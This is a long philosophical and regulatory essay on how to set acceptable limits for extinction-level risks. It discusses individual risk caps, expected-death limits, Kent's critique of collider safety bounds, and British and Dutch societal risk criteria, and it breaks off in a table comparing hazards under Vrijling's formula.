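Limits on individual risk exist partly to stop society from placing too much danger on a few people. An extinction risk falls equally on everyone, so it creates no such unfair burden for a limit to prevent. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter on when regulators may treat a risk as too small to manage, describes individual limits as appropriate where people face relatively high risks. It warns that these limits can misdirect money and effort when a risk is low, fairly evenly spread, and a concern because of the number of people who share it.

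Defenders of the cap can reply that it also limits how much danger anyone faces, even when everyone faces the same amount. A government that exposed every citizen to a 1 in 10 yearly chance of death would treat them all equally, but a cap would still forbid it.

Equal risk can be unfair in other ways. The owners of an AI company might grow rich from a system that endangers a subsistence farmer as much as it endangers them, although the farmer gains little from it and had no say. A cap cannot account for this unfairness, because the farmer and the owners face the same risk.

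The objection is stronger against the specific number than against having a cap. A level of risk that is fair to the few people most exposed to a nuclear station may not be right when all 8 billion people face it together.

### What a person loses when others die too

The argument has so far assumed that dying is equally bad for a person however many others die. Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives a reason to doubt this. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. In a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile. Scheffler thinks that people in these situations would stop caring about much of what they do, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists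 medical research, political activism, building institutions and having children among the activities that would lose their value, and possibly art and the pleasures of food as well. One lesson, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that we are less egoistic than we think.

If Scheffler is right, two hazards that pose the same risk to a person can matter differently to her, even if she thinks mainly of her own life. If a cancer researcher dies in an ordinary accident, her colleagues can continue her work, but extinction would end it. Her family could also receive compensation after an accident, whereas after extinction nobody could pay or receive it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* observes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify risky but useful activities.

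An ex ante contractualist can include these losses in each person's prospects and lower the risk limit accordingly. If dying in an extinction is twice as bad for someone as dying while humanity survives, a 1 in 2 million chance of the first is as bad for her as a 1 in a million chance of the second. To lower a limit of 1 in a million to Russell's 1 in 100 million this way, dying in an extinction would have to be 100 times as bad for each person. To lower it to 1 in a billion, it would have to be 1,000 times as bad. Scheffler's scenarios do not establish that it is that much worse.

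There are also reasons to doubt that Scheffler's conclusions apply to a small risk of sudden extinction. People in his scenarios live with the knowledge that humanity is going to end. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would hardly discourage anyone from starting a research project, and a sudden catastrophe would leave no one alive to be discouraged. The remaining argument is that it is bad for a person if her projects fail after her death, but someone who cares only about her own experiences could reject it. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman distinguishes how people would react to news that humanity will end from how they ought to react, and argues that the answers challenge some of the conclusions Scheffler seems inclined to draw.

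Shared risk can even spare people bereavement. Someone with four close relatives, each with an independent one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, has about a four-in-a-million chance of losing one of them that year. If the risk were instead that everyone would die together, nobody would be left to grieve.

### Counting actual victims

*Ex post* contractualists judge a risky act by the complaints of the people it will actually harm. Scanlon once took this approach, though Rüger notes that he has since changed his position and credited Frick's work. In the vaccine example, the risky vaccine is practically certain to kill at least one child. That child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours the safe vaccine. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, states the principle as discounting a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm,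 not by the chance that any particular person will.

If each person faced an independent one-in-a-million risk of death every year, about 8,000 people would die annually, and it seems a poor answer to tell the victims that the risk was negligible. This looks like a serious objection to a cap on individual risk. For a shared risk, however, the same reasoning supports the cap.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) compares three cases in which each person faces the same risk but the possible number of deaths differs. A government must stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. With one method, Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg. Any other method gives each of 40 million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. In Wheel, a roulette wheel kills exactly one Californian. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and may fire independently of the rest.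 In Gas, a chemical reaction kills either all 40 million or nobody.

To compare these cases, Steuwer ranks the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. The worst-off person's complaint is then against death, discounted by the chance that nobody dies. The table also includes the scattered accidents and the extinction event, in both of which each of 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million yearly risk.

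| Hazard | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that the worst-off person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100% |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63% |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |
| Scattered accidents | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | practically 100% |
| Extinction event | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |

With scattered accidents, even the person in 7,700th place has more than a 99.9% chance of dying, so thousands of people have complaints at nearly full strength. With the extinction event, each of the 8 billion places in the ranking has a complaint discounted to a one-in-a-million chance of death, and Bob's leg would easily outweigh any one of those. An ex post contractualist who refuses to add up such small complaints could forbid the scattered accidents and permit the extinction event, because the extinction event will almost certainly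 have no victims to whom anyone would owe a justification.

Curran accepts a difference of this kind. If the 100 million citizens in her example ran independent risks, the philanthropist could tell the ten patients that he expected to save fifty other people. But because the citizens share one risk, he is almost certain that the research will save nobody. Curran thinks expected deaths matter when they indicate what we can reasonably expect to happen, which they don't in this case.

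Steuwer agrees that ex post contractualists should permit Gas, but he counts this against their theory. Ex post contractualists would have to give up the plausible idea that a death is equally bad however many other people die with it. They would also leave unidentified people unprotected in some cases, which is what they accuse ex ante contractualists of doing. Not every ex post view has this result. Francis thinks Otsuka might count the expected number of victims instead, and in that case the shared hazard would have no advantage.

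Ex ante contractualists object to the ex post method itself. Suppose Bill holds one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets and will die if his number comes up. Ex post contractualists can treat his risk as trivial if he is the only person with a ticket. But if 99 million people each hold one, somebody will almost certainly die, so ex post contractualists treat the danger as grave. Francis reports that Frick asks why a victim's complaint should be weaker merely because nobody else would have died in his place.

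Francis rejects both theories and argues that small risks of death count against deaths that are certain. In his central example, we can help either eight million New Yorkers, who have a 1 in 10,000 chance of all dying together, or 100 Texans, who will certainly die without help. The standard ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans. Francis would help the New Yorkers, because their many small claims are claims against death and can add up to more than the Texans' claims. On his view, a one-in-a-million risk that each person would ignore can still be serious when 8 billion people share it.

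## The view that expected deaths should set the limit

If many small risks can add up to a serious one, the limit on a hazard should depend on how many people it threatens. The simplest such limit is a cap on expected deaths, which lowers each person's permitted risk as the exposed population grows. For a hazard that threatens everyone, the permitted risk could fall far below one in a million. The exact figure depends on how many expected deaths the regulator allows, and published suggestions differ by many powers of ten.

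### Why the number of people exposed matters

In *Against "individual risk"* (2005), Adler gives examples of US agencies basing decisions on individual risk. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated a carcinogen as hazardous waste if dumping it in unregulated landfills would give highly exposed people a risk of death above 1 in 10,000. When it cleaned up old toxic dumps, it aimed for a lifetime risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the most exposed person. The Food and Drug Administration traditionally used a cut-off of 1 in a million for some carcinogens in food. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), Adler calls cut-offs for very small risks a widespread feature of US risk regulation.

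Some of these limits cover a whole lifetime. A risk of one in a million over 70 years is about 1 in 70 million a year, much stricter than the UK's broadly acceptable level. Applying that limit to extinction would permit about 114 expected deaths a year instead of 8,000.

Adler rejects one explanation for these rules because it ignores how many people are exposed. On this explanation, many chemicals cause cancer in animals at high enough doses, and ordinary doses will probably kill somebody if enough people receive them. An agency cannot ban every such chemical, so it needs a cut-off, and a very low risk to the most exposed person looks like a sensible one. Adler illustrates his objection with three hazards that each give every exposed person a one-in-a-million risk of death.

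| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Workplace toxin | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | practically 100% |

If a regulator could remove only one of these hazards, cleaning the water would prevent 10,000 times as many deaths as cleaning the dump. But a cap on individual risk gives no reason to choose the water. Adler therefore wants regulators to use what he calls population risk, the number of deaths that a hazard causes, or another measure that accounts for how many people are exposed. He notes that US programmes for safety hazards, as opposed to health hazards, generally focus on population risk already.

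His example does not settle the case of extinction. The last column of the table assumes that the deaths are independent, so about 100 of the people who drink the water will actually die. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has 8,000 expected deaths, but almost certainly nobody will die. To extend Adler's argument to extinction, we also have to assume that expected deaths measure how bad a risk is even when all the deaths would come at once. A dispute among physicists depended on that assumption.

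### A collider risk that physicists called safe

In 1999 some members of the public worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might destroy the Earth. The main worry was a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, gave theoretical reasons why this should not happen and used astronomical evidence to calculate upper bounds on its probability.

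The main bound from Dar's group was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). He multiplied the bound by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. For each person, the bound is 2 in a billion a year, 500 times below the UK's broadly acceptable level. Kent compares the ten-year figure to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in one year.

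Busza's group found much weaker bounds reassuring. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years still left "a comfortable margin of error". A risk at that level would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised them, they removed the reassurance and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also refined their calculations, lowering the bound to about 1 in 100,000. Spread over ten years, that is one in a million a year, the same as the broadly acceptable level, yet it allows 60,000 expected deaths over the decade.

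Some of the reassurance came from mistakes in reasoning. Dar's group wrote that their bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

Kent believed that the US government authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of the Busza paper. He objected that physicists and administrators had used their personal standards to decide what risk was acceptable. He wanted people, including experts with no stake in such an experiment, to agree on limits well before it took place.

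Kent mentions an earlier limit, reportedly set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the American atomic bomb. Some of Compton's colleagues had asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton had decided not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation to support this figure, and as far as he knew its publication caused no controversy. With 8 billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 24,000 expected deaths.

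### From expected deaths to a probability

The true risk may be lower than the upper bound, or even zero, and Kent accepts that it is zero if current physics is right. But he thinks that when a bound is the only argument for safety, we should ask whether we would go ahead if we knew the true risk was that high.

Kent applies two standards. The first is whether the risk is *negligible*. Nobody would call the risk negligible if an experiment were certain to kill one person, so he requires expected deaths to be well below one. With 6 billion people, the probability of catastrophe then has to be well below 1.6 × 10^-10. The lowest bound from Busza's group was about 2 × 10^-11, which allows roughly one-eighth of an expected death. That meets the standard only if a 1 in 8 chance of killing one person would also count as negligible.

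Kent's figure covers the whole ten-year experiment. With 8 billion people, one expected death over ten years corresponds to a 1 in 80 billion chance of extinction each year. That is 80,000 times stricter than a yearly cap of one in a million, and Kent wants the risk to be well below even this.

The second standard is whether the risk is *acceptable*. Kent asks how many certain deaths people would accept in order to run the collider. He guesses that most would say fewer than about ten, and he is confident that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120. He concludes that a risk as high as the bound would have been unacceptable too. If ten deaths were the most people would accept, the limit with today's population would be a risk of 1 in 800 million over the life of the experiment.

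People accept far more than ten deaths from some activities. In the late 1990s, HSE estimated that domestic gas killed one person a year for every 1.5 million people, or about 40 a year in a country of 60 million. Kent's guess applies to a physics experiment, and he acknowledges that benefits could justify a non-negligible risk.

### Kent's comparison with radioactive waste

Kent reached a much lower limit by comparing the collider with an existing safety policy. In 1992 the UK's National Radiological Protection Board published advice on burying solid radioactive waste. As Kent describes it, the risk of serious harm from a disposal site always had to be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. Rare natural events that could expose people to severe doses of radiation had a separate limit of 1 in a million a year. These limits applied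 to the people most at risk from the site, typically a few to a few hundred people.

Kent reasons that such an event would usually kill fewer than ten people, and he takes five as a typical number. A 1 in a million chance of killing five people means 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For an event that kills 6 billion people to have the same expected deaths, its yearly probability must be

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10^-16

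or roughly 10^-15, one in a quadrillion. Kent concludes that a consistent policy would require the risk of global catastrophe to be well below this, and that counting future generations would lower it further. A limit of 10^-15 is a billion times stricter than a cap of one in a million. It is also a million times stricter than the lower end of Russell's range.

The Board's advice limited the risk to each person, whereas the calculation assumes that the Board meant to limit expected deaths. The UK Health Protection Agency's *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009), which replaced the 1992 advice, describes the old 1 in 100,000 level as a constraint on individual risk to an average member of the most exposed group. The new advice keeps that number and applies it to a person who represents the more highly exposed, whether five people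 or 500 are at risk.

Kent's result therefore depends on the size of the group he starts from. If he had assumed that an event would kill 300 people instead of five, his limit would have been 5 × 10^-14, which is 60 times less strict. If the group at risk is the whole of humanity, no scaling is needed and the limit is one in a million, the same as the cap on individual risk.

The assumption also doesn't fit how UK regulators treat other hazards. If they kept expected deaths from every hazard below 0.000005 a year, a hazard that threatened 60 million people could expose each of them to an annual risk of only 1 in 12 trillion. HSE's broadly acceptable level is 12 million times higher. The strict radiation limit is more likely meant to protect the few people who live closest to the waste.

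The 2009 advice requires operators to meet the limit and also to reduce risks as far as is reasonable. The Health Protection Agency names the number of people exposed as one of the main factors in deciding how far that is. This gives Kent some support, because officials treat a risk to 5 million people as more serious than the same risk to five. But operators have to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it, so this duty does not produce a fixed probability such as 10^-15.

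Kent's calculation multiplies a small risk by a large population, and the official warning against adding up trivial radiation doses does not apply to it. The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against adding up such doses across many people to calculate a number of cancer deaths, and the Agency agrees. The Agency is worried about forecasts over very long periods, which depend on guesses about how many people there will be and how they will live. With a killer strangelet, the probability is tiny, but the harm to each person would be death, and we know how many people are alive now.

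The 2009 advice omits both of the one-in-a-million levels that Kent cited. The Agency included them in a draft but removed them after a public consultation. It dropped the limit on severe doses from natural events partly because estimates of the probability of such events are not very reliable. Repeating Kent's calculation with the 1 in 100,000 level gives about 10^-14. Planners may also leave out natural catastrophes, such as a large meteorite impact, that would do far more harm than the radiation they released.

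The radiation limit therefore does not support the figure of 10^-15. Someone could defend that figure by arguing that every hazard should have the same limit on expected deaths and that 0.000005 a year is the right limit, but they would need reasons other than UK policy. Kent based his limit of 1.6 × 10^-10 on the judgement that one certain death is not negligible, so it does not depend on UK policy.

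### How many expected deaths to allow

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, also used expected deaths to judge a more powerful collider, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They wrote *l* for the acceptable number of expected deaths from operating it. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the probability P of destroying the Earth then has to satisfy

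6,500,000,000 × P ≤ *l*

They set *l* at 1,000 to illustrate the formula, but did not say what it should be. That value limits P to about 1.5 in 10 million. A limit of 1,000 deaths is a hundred times what Kent thought people would accept from RHIC.

The table converts these figures to a population of 8 billion.

| Expected deaths allowed | Source of the figure | Permitted probability of killing everyone |
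|---|---|---|
| 8,000 a year | Cap of one in a million on individual risk | 1 in 1 million a year |
| 1,000 in total | Illustration for the Large Hadron Collider | 1 in 8 million in total |
| 10 in total | Guess at what people would accept from RHIC | 1 in 800 million in total |
| 1 in total | Upper limit for a negligible risk | 1 in 8 billion in total |
| 0.000005 a year | Kent's interpretation of the radiation limit | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion a year |

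Someone who accepts expected deaths as the right measure must therefore still choose a limit. The cap on individual risk can be placed in the same table, so someone who uses this measure and considers 8,000 expected deaths a year acceptable could still support the cap.

A limit on expected deaths can leave a few people in great danger, as with the plant and its ten neighbours, but not when the hazard is extinction, because everyone then faces the same risk. In a world of 8 billion people, any limit below 8,000 expected deaths a year from extinction also keeps each person's annual risk below one in a million.

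### The reply that multiplying is "absurd"

Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the risk, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replied that a probability means little until we know what is at stake, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a dollar is better than the same chance of losing a million dollars. He also cited the remark as a reason not to automatically trust the experts whom institutions choose to defend their experiments.

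De Rujula's remark could mean that 120 deaths is not a possible outcome, since the collider would kill everyone or no one. Kent agrees that nobody would expect such an experiment to kill anyone, in the everyday sense of "expect". If a factory runs for centuries, its average yearly death toll will come close to the expected one, but extinction can happen only once, so there is no long run to average over. The case for counting expected deaths therefore has to rest on a claim about how bad it is to take a risk, not on a forecast of how many people will die.

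People who hold the per-person view can agree with Kent that an experiment certain to kill 120 people would be intolerable, but deny that a tiny risk to each of 6 billion people is comparable. Kent does not discuss this view, so his argument persuades only those who already accept that small risks to many people add up.

The remark might also mean that multiplying a bound makes an imaginary danger look like a death toll. The figure of 120 is the most expected deaths that the astronomical evidence allowed, and the theoretical arguments suggested that the true number was zero. Kent allows for this, since he criticised only the claim that the bounds were reassuring enough on their own. He did not examine whether the theoretical arguments were reassuring enough.

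Kent also answers the complaint that limits as strict as his would make progress impossible. He thinks it is too early to worry about this until someone identifies particular activities that could not meet the limits, and he believes further research could have greatly reduced the risk bounds for RHIC.

Ord and colleagues discuss a more extreme version of the complaint. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a limit on expected deaths might seem to forbid even that. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel out. This reply would not apply to a technology if someone has described a plausible way it could cause extinction.

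Another objection is that people care about more than staying alive. Many people choose risky pleasures, and humanity might reasonably do the same if worrying about tiny risks would spoil its quality of life. Kent considers this arguable, but he still prefers to count lives because more people agree on their value than on any alternative.

### What depends on aversion to large losses

Kent claims that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is *at least* as bad as the certainty of killing 120. He relies on two principles. The first is risk aversion: a gamble is worth no more than the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, if outcome x₁ has probability p₁ and value V(x₁), and so on for the others, the value of the gamble X satisfies

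V(X) ≤ p₁V(x₁) + p₂V(x₂) + …

The second principle is that deaths do not become less bad, on average, as their number rises. Since 6 billion is 50 million times 120, killing 6 billion people is at least 50 million times as bad as killing 120. By the first principle, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is therefore at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, because 50 million × 0.00000002 = 1.

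The calculation also works without any aversion to large losses. If a gamble is exactly as bad as its average outcome, and every death counts the same, the collider risk is exactly as bad as 120 certain deaths, and counting deaths is enough to produce the limit of 1.6 × 10^-10. Even the limit of 10^-15 can be reached without aversion, though it does depend on Kent's doubtful interpretation of the radiation limit. Aversion is a reason to go lower still. Ord and colleagues use the same reasoning to avoid taking a position on whether people should be averse to risk, since a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss either way.

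That leaves out people who think a shared risk is *less* bad than its expected deaths suggest, such as ex post contractualists who refuse to add up small complaints. Kent supports his principles with examples about money. People buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, and investors demand higher returns for riskier investments. A large financial loss can do disproportionate harm because it leaves someone with less to live on, but this does not show that the badness of deaths grows faster than their number.

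The Health Protection Agency notes that society tends to view rare, severe events differently from frequent, minor ones. It therefore tells planners to consider probability and consequences separately, but it does not say that rare disasters should count for more.

Kent does not say how much extra weight a large loss should have. If killing 8 billion people at once were ten times as bad as 8 billion separate deaths, a limit of one expected death would allow a 1 in 80 billion chance of extinction instead of 1 in 8 billion. If the limit were one expected death over ten years, extinction would have to be 12,500 times as bad as the same number of separate deaths to justify 10^-15 a year without the radiation comparison.

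## The view that larger accidents need stricter limits

Kent left open how much extra weight a large accident should get, but regulators of chemical plants and similar sites have had to choose numbers. Besides limiting individual risk, some also limit how often an accident may kill many people at once, and the permitted frequency can fall steeply as the death toll rises. British and Dutch regulators did not have in mind an event that kills all 8 billion people, but extending their limits to one would allow a yearly probability of at most 1 in 800 billion under the British limit and 1 in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros) under the Dutch one.

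### Why regulators limit large accidents separately

HSE distinguishes individual concerns, which are about what a hazard could do to a person, their family and the things they value, from societal concerns. Societal concerns are about harm to society as a whole, including the institutions that are supposed to protect people. These concerns cover more than societal risk, since people can also object to a hazard because it threatens children, or because some people bear the danger while others benefit.

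One reason for a separate limit is that a low risk to each person can add up to a total that the public will not accept. HSE gives the political reaction to a railway disaster as an example. Another reason is that people may lose confidence in the operator, the regulator and the government after a disaster, even if the precautions were very good and the chance of an accident was remote. *Societal Risk Evaluation Of The Near Earth Object Impact Hazard* (Crowther, Tremayne-Smith and colleagues, 2005) also describes a widely held view that individuals may worry mainly about the risk to themselves, but the state should be concerned with societal risk.

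These concerns depend on more than the number of deaths. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, off the south coast of England. Few people had died in such activities before, but the government introduced a licensing system of the kind it normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on adventures.

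The argument from trust is weak for extinction because nobody would be left to lose confidence in the regulator, although a government could lose trust beforehand if voters learned that it had accepted some chance of extinction. The argument applies much better to a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity, because the survivors would ask who had allowed it. The concern about total deaths and the state's interest in protecting its population both extend to extinction more easily than the argument from trust does.

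HSE also believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would rule out any activity with any chance of causing extinction. But HSE doesn't say how bad a consequence must be to count as extreme, and almost any activity could have some tiny chance of a terrible outcome.

The size of an accident also affects how much an operator has to spend on safety. British law requires operators to reduce risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a guide for inspectors of sites with major accident hazards, says this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Two plants with the same expected deaths may therefore need different precautions. The guide suggests that operators sort possible accidents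 into bands by death toll, with a top band for anything over 1,000.

### A British point and a Dutch line

HSE proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

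The figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had a cluster of hazardous installations close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that a criterion based on this case may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

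The British criterion is a single point on an F-N graph. HSE does not specify how much rarer an accident should be if it would kill 500 people or 5,000, and refers readers to another document for ways to extend the criterion. O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, wrote in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (2009) that the UK still had no widely agreed criteria for societal risk, and called HSE's figure an "indicative point". HSE estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it.

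The Netherlands has a full line. As TU Delft describes it, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people should satisfy

F(N) ≤ 10^-3 ÷ N²

An accident that kills 10 or more people should therefore happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years. The line covers the danger that major industrial sites, such as chemical plants and stations selling liquefied petroleum gas, pose to people living nearby. Authorities apply it to each facility separately, as a reference value. They must give reasons for letting a plant exceed the line, and must also justify the risk from a plant that stays below it.

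### What the slope of a line means

Both kinds of limit fit the general formula F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α. The constant C sets the height of the line, and α sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Taking logarithms gives

log F = log C − α × log N

so on a graph with logarithmic axes the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α.

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. F × N stays the same along the line, so a plant with only one possible accident is allowed the same expected deaths however large that accident is. TU Delft calls such a line risk neutral. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. This line builds in catastrophe aversion, because it permits fewer expected deaths as the accident gets larger. Whether the public has such an aversion is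 disputed.

O'Donnell shows sample lines with no such aversion, and so a slope of −1, though they were only one possible approach. A line with that slope through the British point gives F(N) ≤ 0.01 ÷ N, since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01. The table compares this line with the Dutch one.

| Deaths, N or more | British point extended with a slope of −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
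| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 sextillion |

The British and Dutch figures also differ in legal weight. A risk above the British figure is considered intolerable, while Dutch authorities may accept a risk above theirs if they can justify it.

For a hazard that kills everyone exposed to it or no one, a societal limit becomes stricter than a one-in-a-million cap on individual risk once the death toll is large enough. The threshold is 10,000 deaths for the extended British line and about 32 for the Dutch line. Below those numbers, the individual cap is stricter. TU Delft recommends calculating the permitted probability from each kind of limit and using the strictest. In its example of Dutch areas protected by dikes, the individual limit is stricter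 where a flood would kill fewer than about ten people, and the societal limit is stricter where it would kill many.

### Extending the lines to everyone

For extinction, the extended British line gives a limit of 0.01 ÷ 8 billion, or 1.25 × 10^-12 a year. This is 800,000 times stricter than a cap of one in a million and 800 times stricter than the lower end of Russell's range. The Dutch line gives 10^-3 ÷ (8 billion)², or about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year.

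These results depend heavily on the slope. A line with a slope of −2 through the British point gives about 8 × 10^-21 instead of 1.25 × 10^-12. With no line at all, the criterion taken literally would tolerate a yearly chance of extinction of up to 1 in 5,000, because extinction kills "50 or more" people. That is 200 times the cap on individual risk. Nobody would defend this reading, but it shows that a single point determines little about an event 160 million times larger.

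The British result is very strict even though a slope of −1 includes no aversion to large accidents. It applies a limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year to everyone in the world, and it has the same weakness as Kent's comparison with radioactive waste. That limit may be reasonable for one industrial site that endangers one neighbourhood, but the UK has 1,400 such sites. If each had one possible accident and was exactly at the limit, together they would cause 14 expected deaths a year. The same total for extinction would allow a yearly probability of 1 in 570 million, which is within Russell's range. Starting from the whole industry instead of one site therefore raises the permitted probability by a factor of 1,400, and HSE's criterion does not specify which to use for AI.

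### The asteroid that a British task force judged intolerable

One official body has applied British safety standards to a global catastrophe. In January 2000 the UK government set up a three-person task force, chaired by Harry Atkinson, to advise it on asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. The Task Force on Potentially Hazardous Near Earth Objects (2000) considered an asteroid 1 kilometre across that would put a quarter of the world's population at risk. It concluded that even if such an impact happened only once in 100,000 years on average, the risk of so many casualties "would significantly exceed a tolerable level" by the UK safety standards of the time. An industrial operator responsible for such a risk would have to reduce it.

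The limits on individual risk do not support this conclusion. If the impact kills a quarter of humanity, each person's yearly risk is 0.25 ÷ 100,000, or 2.5 in a million. That falls in HSE's tolerable region, above the broadly acceptable level but 40 times below the upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

Other estimates are lower still. A table in the Task Force's report gives several possible sizes at which an asteroid would start to have global effects. On the middle assumption, an impact kills 1.5 billion people, a quarter of the world's population at the time, once every 500,000 years, so each person's risk is 1 in 2 million a year. Atkinson's *Risks to the Earth from impacts of asteroids and comets* gives the lifetime chance of dying from an impact of any size as about 1 in 20,000. Spread over 70 years, this is about 1 in 1.4 million a year, which is within HSE's broadly acceptable region.

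The Task Force must therefore have used something other than a limit on individual risk, but they did not name the criterion or give a number for it. They mentioned only well-established criteria that organisations such as HSE had developed from experience. The table compares the asteroid with the criteria they could have used, assuming 1.5 billion deaths.

| Possible criterion | Limit per year | Asteroid | Result |
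|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit on individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 40 times below the limit |
| HSE's point for 50 or more deaths, not extended | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 times below the limit |
| HSE's suggestion for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | At the limit |
| British point extended with a slope of −1 | 1 in 150 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million times above the limit |

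Only the sloping line clearly makes the asteroid intolerable. Some evidence suggests that the Task Force thought in terms of societal risk. It referred to "such casualty levels", and its bibliography includes HSE's 1999 discussion draft of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 1998 research report on societal risks, and a 1997 talk on whether the risk from asteroids is tolerable. The Task Force's secretary, Richard Tremayne-Smith, also argued with other researchers in 2005 that societal risk was the most appropriate measure for asteroids. None of this shows that the Task Force calculated a limit for 1.5 billion deaths.

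Atkinson himself gives a simpler explanation, comparing the asteroid with the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, whose designers originally aimed for less than one meltdown in 100,000 years. He says that risk later seemed unacceptably high, and reducing it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An asteroid impact with a similar frequency would be far worse than a meltdown, so by this reasoning it must be intolerable too. Russell also started from the accepted frequency of a meltdown, and neither argument needs a formula for how much rarer the worse event should be.

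Atkinson adds that a company that owned the asteroid would be prosecuted for not reducing the risk. The company could be prosecuted even if the risk were tolerable, because operators have to reduce tolerable risks wherever this is reasonably practicable. A prosecution therefore wouldn't show that the risk had exceeded a fixed limit.

The smaller asteroids in the Task Force's table can be used to test HSE's criterion. The report estimates that objects between 50 and 300 metres across kill an average of 5,000 people once every 250 years. This is 20 expected deaths a year in a population of 6 billion, so each person's annual risk is only 1 in 300 million. But on an F-N curve, these impacts count towards the frequency of all events that kill 50 or more people, which HSE limits to 1 in 5,000 a year. Their frequency of 1 in 250 a year is twenty times that limit, so HSE's criterion would class them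 as intolerable even though the risk to each person is negligible. One explanation is that societal limits identify dangers that individual limits miss. Another is that HSE wrote its criterion for a single site, and the whole Earth is too large an area to apply it to.

### Vrijling's formula

Dutch engineers have proposed a different way to penalise large accidents. Vrijling and colleagues developed it in the 1990s with flood defences in mind, building on the work of a technical committee that advised on them. They wanted a limit for a whole country that could then be divided among individual sites. TU Delft gives it as

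E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

Here E is the expected number of deaths per year and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly death toll. The number k sets how strongly to penalise variation, and its proposed value is 3. The factor β depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much people benefit from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding, and 0.01 for a factory that gives its neighbours no benefit. The engineers based these values on accident statistics, assuming that the number of deaths already occurring in a society reflects what it accepts.

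Unlike a cap on individual risk, this formula can distinguish the three hazards that each give everyone a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death.

| Hazard | Expected deaths, E | Standard deviation, σ | E + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered accidents | 8,000 | 89 | about 8,270 |
| Event that kills 1% | 8,000 | about 800,000 | about 2.4 million |
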